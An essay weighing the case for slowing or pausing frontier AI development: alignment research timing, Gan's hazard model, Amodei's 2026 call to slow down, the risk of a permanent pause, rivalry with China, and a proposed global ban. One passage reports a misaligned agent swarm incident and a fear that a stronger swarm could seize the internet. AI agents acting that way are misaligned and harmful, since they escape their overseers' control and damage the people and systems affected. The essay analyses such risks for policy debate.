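In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer the argument that slowing AI would slow alignment research too. The argument is that researchers need strong AI systems to study, because a method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one. Strong systems can also help with the research. OpenAI once planned to build an AI alignment researcher as good as a human one and have it help align more powerful systems. If all progress in alignment came from better AI, halving the speed of AI progress would also halve the speed of alignment progress, and developers would reach each level of capability later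 but know no more about how to control it.

Amodei thinks something like this was true until recently. He says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

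Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most direct reply is that speed leaves researchers less time with each system. Suppose a company builds five generations of AI before it reaches a dangerous one. If each generation lasts a year, its researchers get five years of work with them. If each lasts six months, they get two and a half, and they know less when they reach the dangerous system. So the need for advanced systems may justify hurrying through the stages where researchers can learn little, but it is also a reason to spend longer on the later ones, as in Bostrom's plan for a pause after AGI.

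Much safety research also helps only developers who can stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a company is safe as long as its most capable AI stays below the level the company knows how to handle. Tests can warn the company that it is about to cross that level, but the warning helps little if the company is racing and can't stop. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, agrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time at each stage, although AI systems that do alignment research would help a lot.

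Alignment would also remove only one of the five dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Somebody could use a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power, or a country that was losing the race could start a war to stop the winner. Governments would have to deal with these dangers through laws and treaties, which better AI can't speed up very much. A delay would give governments more time, though they might not use it.

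### A year of safety research first

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much safety a limited delay could add. Gan imagines a government that promises to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises to delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't overtake it. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

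In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against later systems as well as the current one. The hazard at any moment is

(danger of running the current system + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*).

Every time *S* grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves.

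Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research at the company's usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

Gan prefers a policy called "learn-then-replay". The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, for up to a year. It then carries out its original development plan, with every milestone a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety.

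Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the hazard almost six times. If it uses all its computing power for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take all 30 months and leave no computing power for development.

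| Lowest productivity the government must allow for (Gan's assumption = 100%) | Can it keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | AI services lost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 57% | No | | |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months first | 8% | 4.1% |

An 8% risk is far better than 75%, but these figures aren't evidence that delay works. Gan derived the 8.3% from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treated that regulation as a one-year pause. Anyone who doubts that judgment has no reason to believe the results. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

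Slowing down can make things worse if the extra time doesn't reduce the hazard at all, because the company spends longer running each dangerous system with no better protection. In Gan's scenario, restricting capability research enough to add a year to development would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower that chance by 4.7 points, because the first system isn't very dangerous and the company's extra computing power would afterwards let it move through the riskier stages faster.

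The model also helps test the claim that alignment research needs stronger AI. With Gan's standard assumptions, a year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Even if safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period, the company should still pause at the start, because waiting would leave the early stages unprotected. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless later. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. But even the earliest of these pauses begins with an AI that can replace software engineers, so the results don't support stopping when AI is much weaker than that.

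### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down, even though he hopes for cures to most major diseases by 2036 at the latest and has personal reasons to want them soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that the swarm of agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

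Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This is consistent with his hopes for medicine, because a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by only about 1.6 percentage points to save lives overall. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. If that meant extinction, two years of research would have to remove only 6% to 16% of the risk.

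Others in the industry agreed with him, at least in public. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call on the day he made it, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

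At the end of November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require every company to wait like this, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

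He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He also rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully people build it. That is a good argument for taking care, but whether developers can take enough care without stopping depends on how hard alignment is.

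The AI Futures Project welcomes the steps but thinks they fall far short (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research during the delay, so much of the work that leads to those capabilities goes on. The 14-day wait would matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would do so by three and a half to five months.

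A delay of two or three days would lead to at most about 510,000 deaths, so it would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.006 percentage points to be worthwhile. Six weeks of better security might achieve that. But Amodei's argument was about an extra year or two, and these steps provide far less time.

Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

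### Whether a halted technology would come back

A pause of many years is more likely to become permanent than one of six weeks. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of a permanent pause is small. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people won't forget about it.

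wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, argues that remembering AI isn't enough, because somebody also has to pay for it. On this account, progress in the short run comes from investors putting in more and more money because they expect others to do the same. A pause would break that momentum, and a frightened market might not return for a long time. Researchers would then have only the slow improvement of computer chips to rely on. The author thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that now may be the best chance anyone will get.

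But even slow improvement could eventually produce powerful AI. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in 20 years, which a university could afford. Chips might improve more slowly without AI companies to buy them, and the chip industry already needs more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Even so, the argument about investors gives much more reason to fear a long delay than a permanent one. Supersonic passenger flights ended in 2003 and haven't resumed, but they only saved a few wealthy people a few hours, and far more people would want a machine that could cure most diseases.

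A 20-year delay would still be very bad for people now alive. If AI would have prevented all deaths, about 1.2 billion people would die because of the delay.

The risk of losing investors also depends on what the companies stop doing. If they stopped training stronger models but kept selling their current ones, they would still have income. Gan's policy would hurt them much more. Customers would get nothing for 30 months in the version with a full year of safety research, and nothing for seven and a half months in the shortest version. Gan assumes that computing power would keep quadrupling every year regardless, but it's hard to see who would pay for that unless governments did.

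The more a pause would improve AI safety, the more risk of a permanent pause we can accept. Suppose a launch today has a probability *a* of going well, a launch after the pause has a higher probability *b*, and the pause has a probability *q* of never ending. If we count never building AI as a failure, the pause improves humanity's chances when (1 − *q*) × *b* > *a*, that is, when *q* < 1 − *a*/*b*.

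| Chance of success now | Chance of success after the pause | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 38% |
| 80% | 95% | 16% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% |

Someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe therefore has good reason to worry about even a small chance that a pause would be permanent, while someone who expects a 50% chance of disaster can accept a much higher risk of a permanent pause.

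### When a rival would build it anyway

Many people want the United States to move quickly for a different reason. They believe China will build advanced AI whatever Americans do. This argument would work even if AI cured no diseases, as long as it gave its owner great military power. It also conflicts with the argument about benefits, because if a rival is certain to build the same AI soon, American delay doesn't deprive the world of cures for long.

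The rival replaces human researchers in the earlier formula, so the world waits no longer than the rival takes to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The table applies these estimates to a five-year pause and assumes that the rival, once it catches up, advances as fast as the leader would have and shares its cures with everyone.

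| Who pauses for five years | How long the world waits | Most lives lost by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | 6 months | 31 million |
| The United States and China | 2 years | 124 million |
| Everyone | 5 years | 310 million |

A country that pauses alone therefore harms the world's patients much less than the benefits argument implies, but it also gains much less time for safety research. It also loses control over how carefully others build the AI and what they use it for. Amodei has this worry when he says that authoritarian states must not build it first. This loss of control is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, whatever AI does for medicine.

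Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival's plans aren't fixed. They use a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to race, and they score the outcomes for one country.

| | Both hold back | It races, rival holds back | Both race | It holds back, rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

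With the supporters' scores, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the scores because they think a race is more dangerous than supporters admit, that winning may not bring lasting dominance, and that cooperation has benefits of its own. Each country then does best by copying the other. Their numbers imply that a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, though they warn against reading much into the exact figures. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

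They also doubt that speed would produce much of a lead. Companies in 2025 couldn't reliably stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and a country that steals its rival's best system benefits from the rival's faster progress. Racing could also persuade another country to join the race.

A company or country could pause for a limited time to test whether others would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander, a blogger, supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander overlooks a better version of the unilateral pause. A company would stop training stronger models and move its staff to alignment and products. If nobody joined it, it would resume, having lost a few months. Irving admits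 that the evidence about whether others were following would often be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.

### An agreement to stop everywhere

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, want the United States and China to head a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition could punish violators with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt their projects.

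It would also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is unavoidable, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and inspectors can't watch every home computer.

People could keep using existing AI, and the agreement exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Patients would therefore still benefit from human research and some of the tools that Aguirre and others recommend. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose other benefits, that the United States would give up its lead and that governments could abuse inspection powers. They also say that the political will doesn't exist yet, so they suggest starting with smaller steps. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes one small step taken since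 then, a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The plan has already become harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do much of the work of improving AI. They wrote that once such systems exist, inspectors would also have to control how people use them, which is more intrusive than controlling training. By Amodei's account, AI began to do a good deal of the work of improving AI in the summer of 2026.

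The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would end it once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. If researchers need stronger systems to meet those conditions, a ban on building them could prevent the conditions from ever being met. Researchers could still study existing models, which would teach them much more than the models of 2023, but methods developed on these models might not work on stronger ones. A pause seems more likely to become permanent this way than through investors losing interest.

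A worldwide halt would stop rivals from building AI first, but patients everywhere would have to wait for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. If we count only people alive today, removing a 10% risk would justify about 13 years of waiting, even for an AI that prevented all deaths. Justifying a longer halt would take a higher risk, much better human medicine in the meantime, or some concern for people not yet born.
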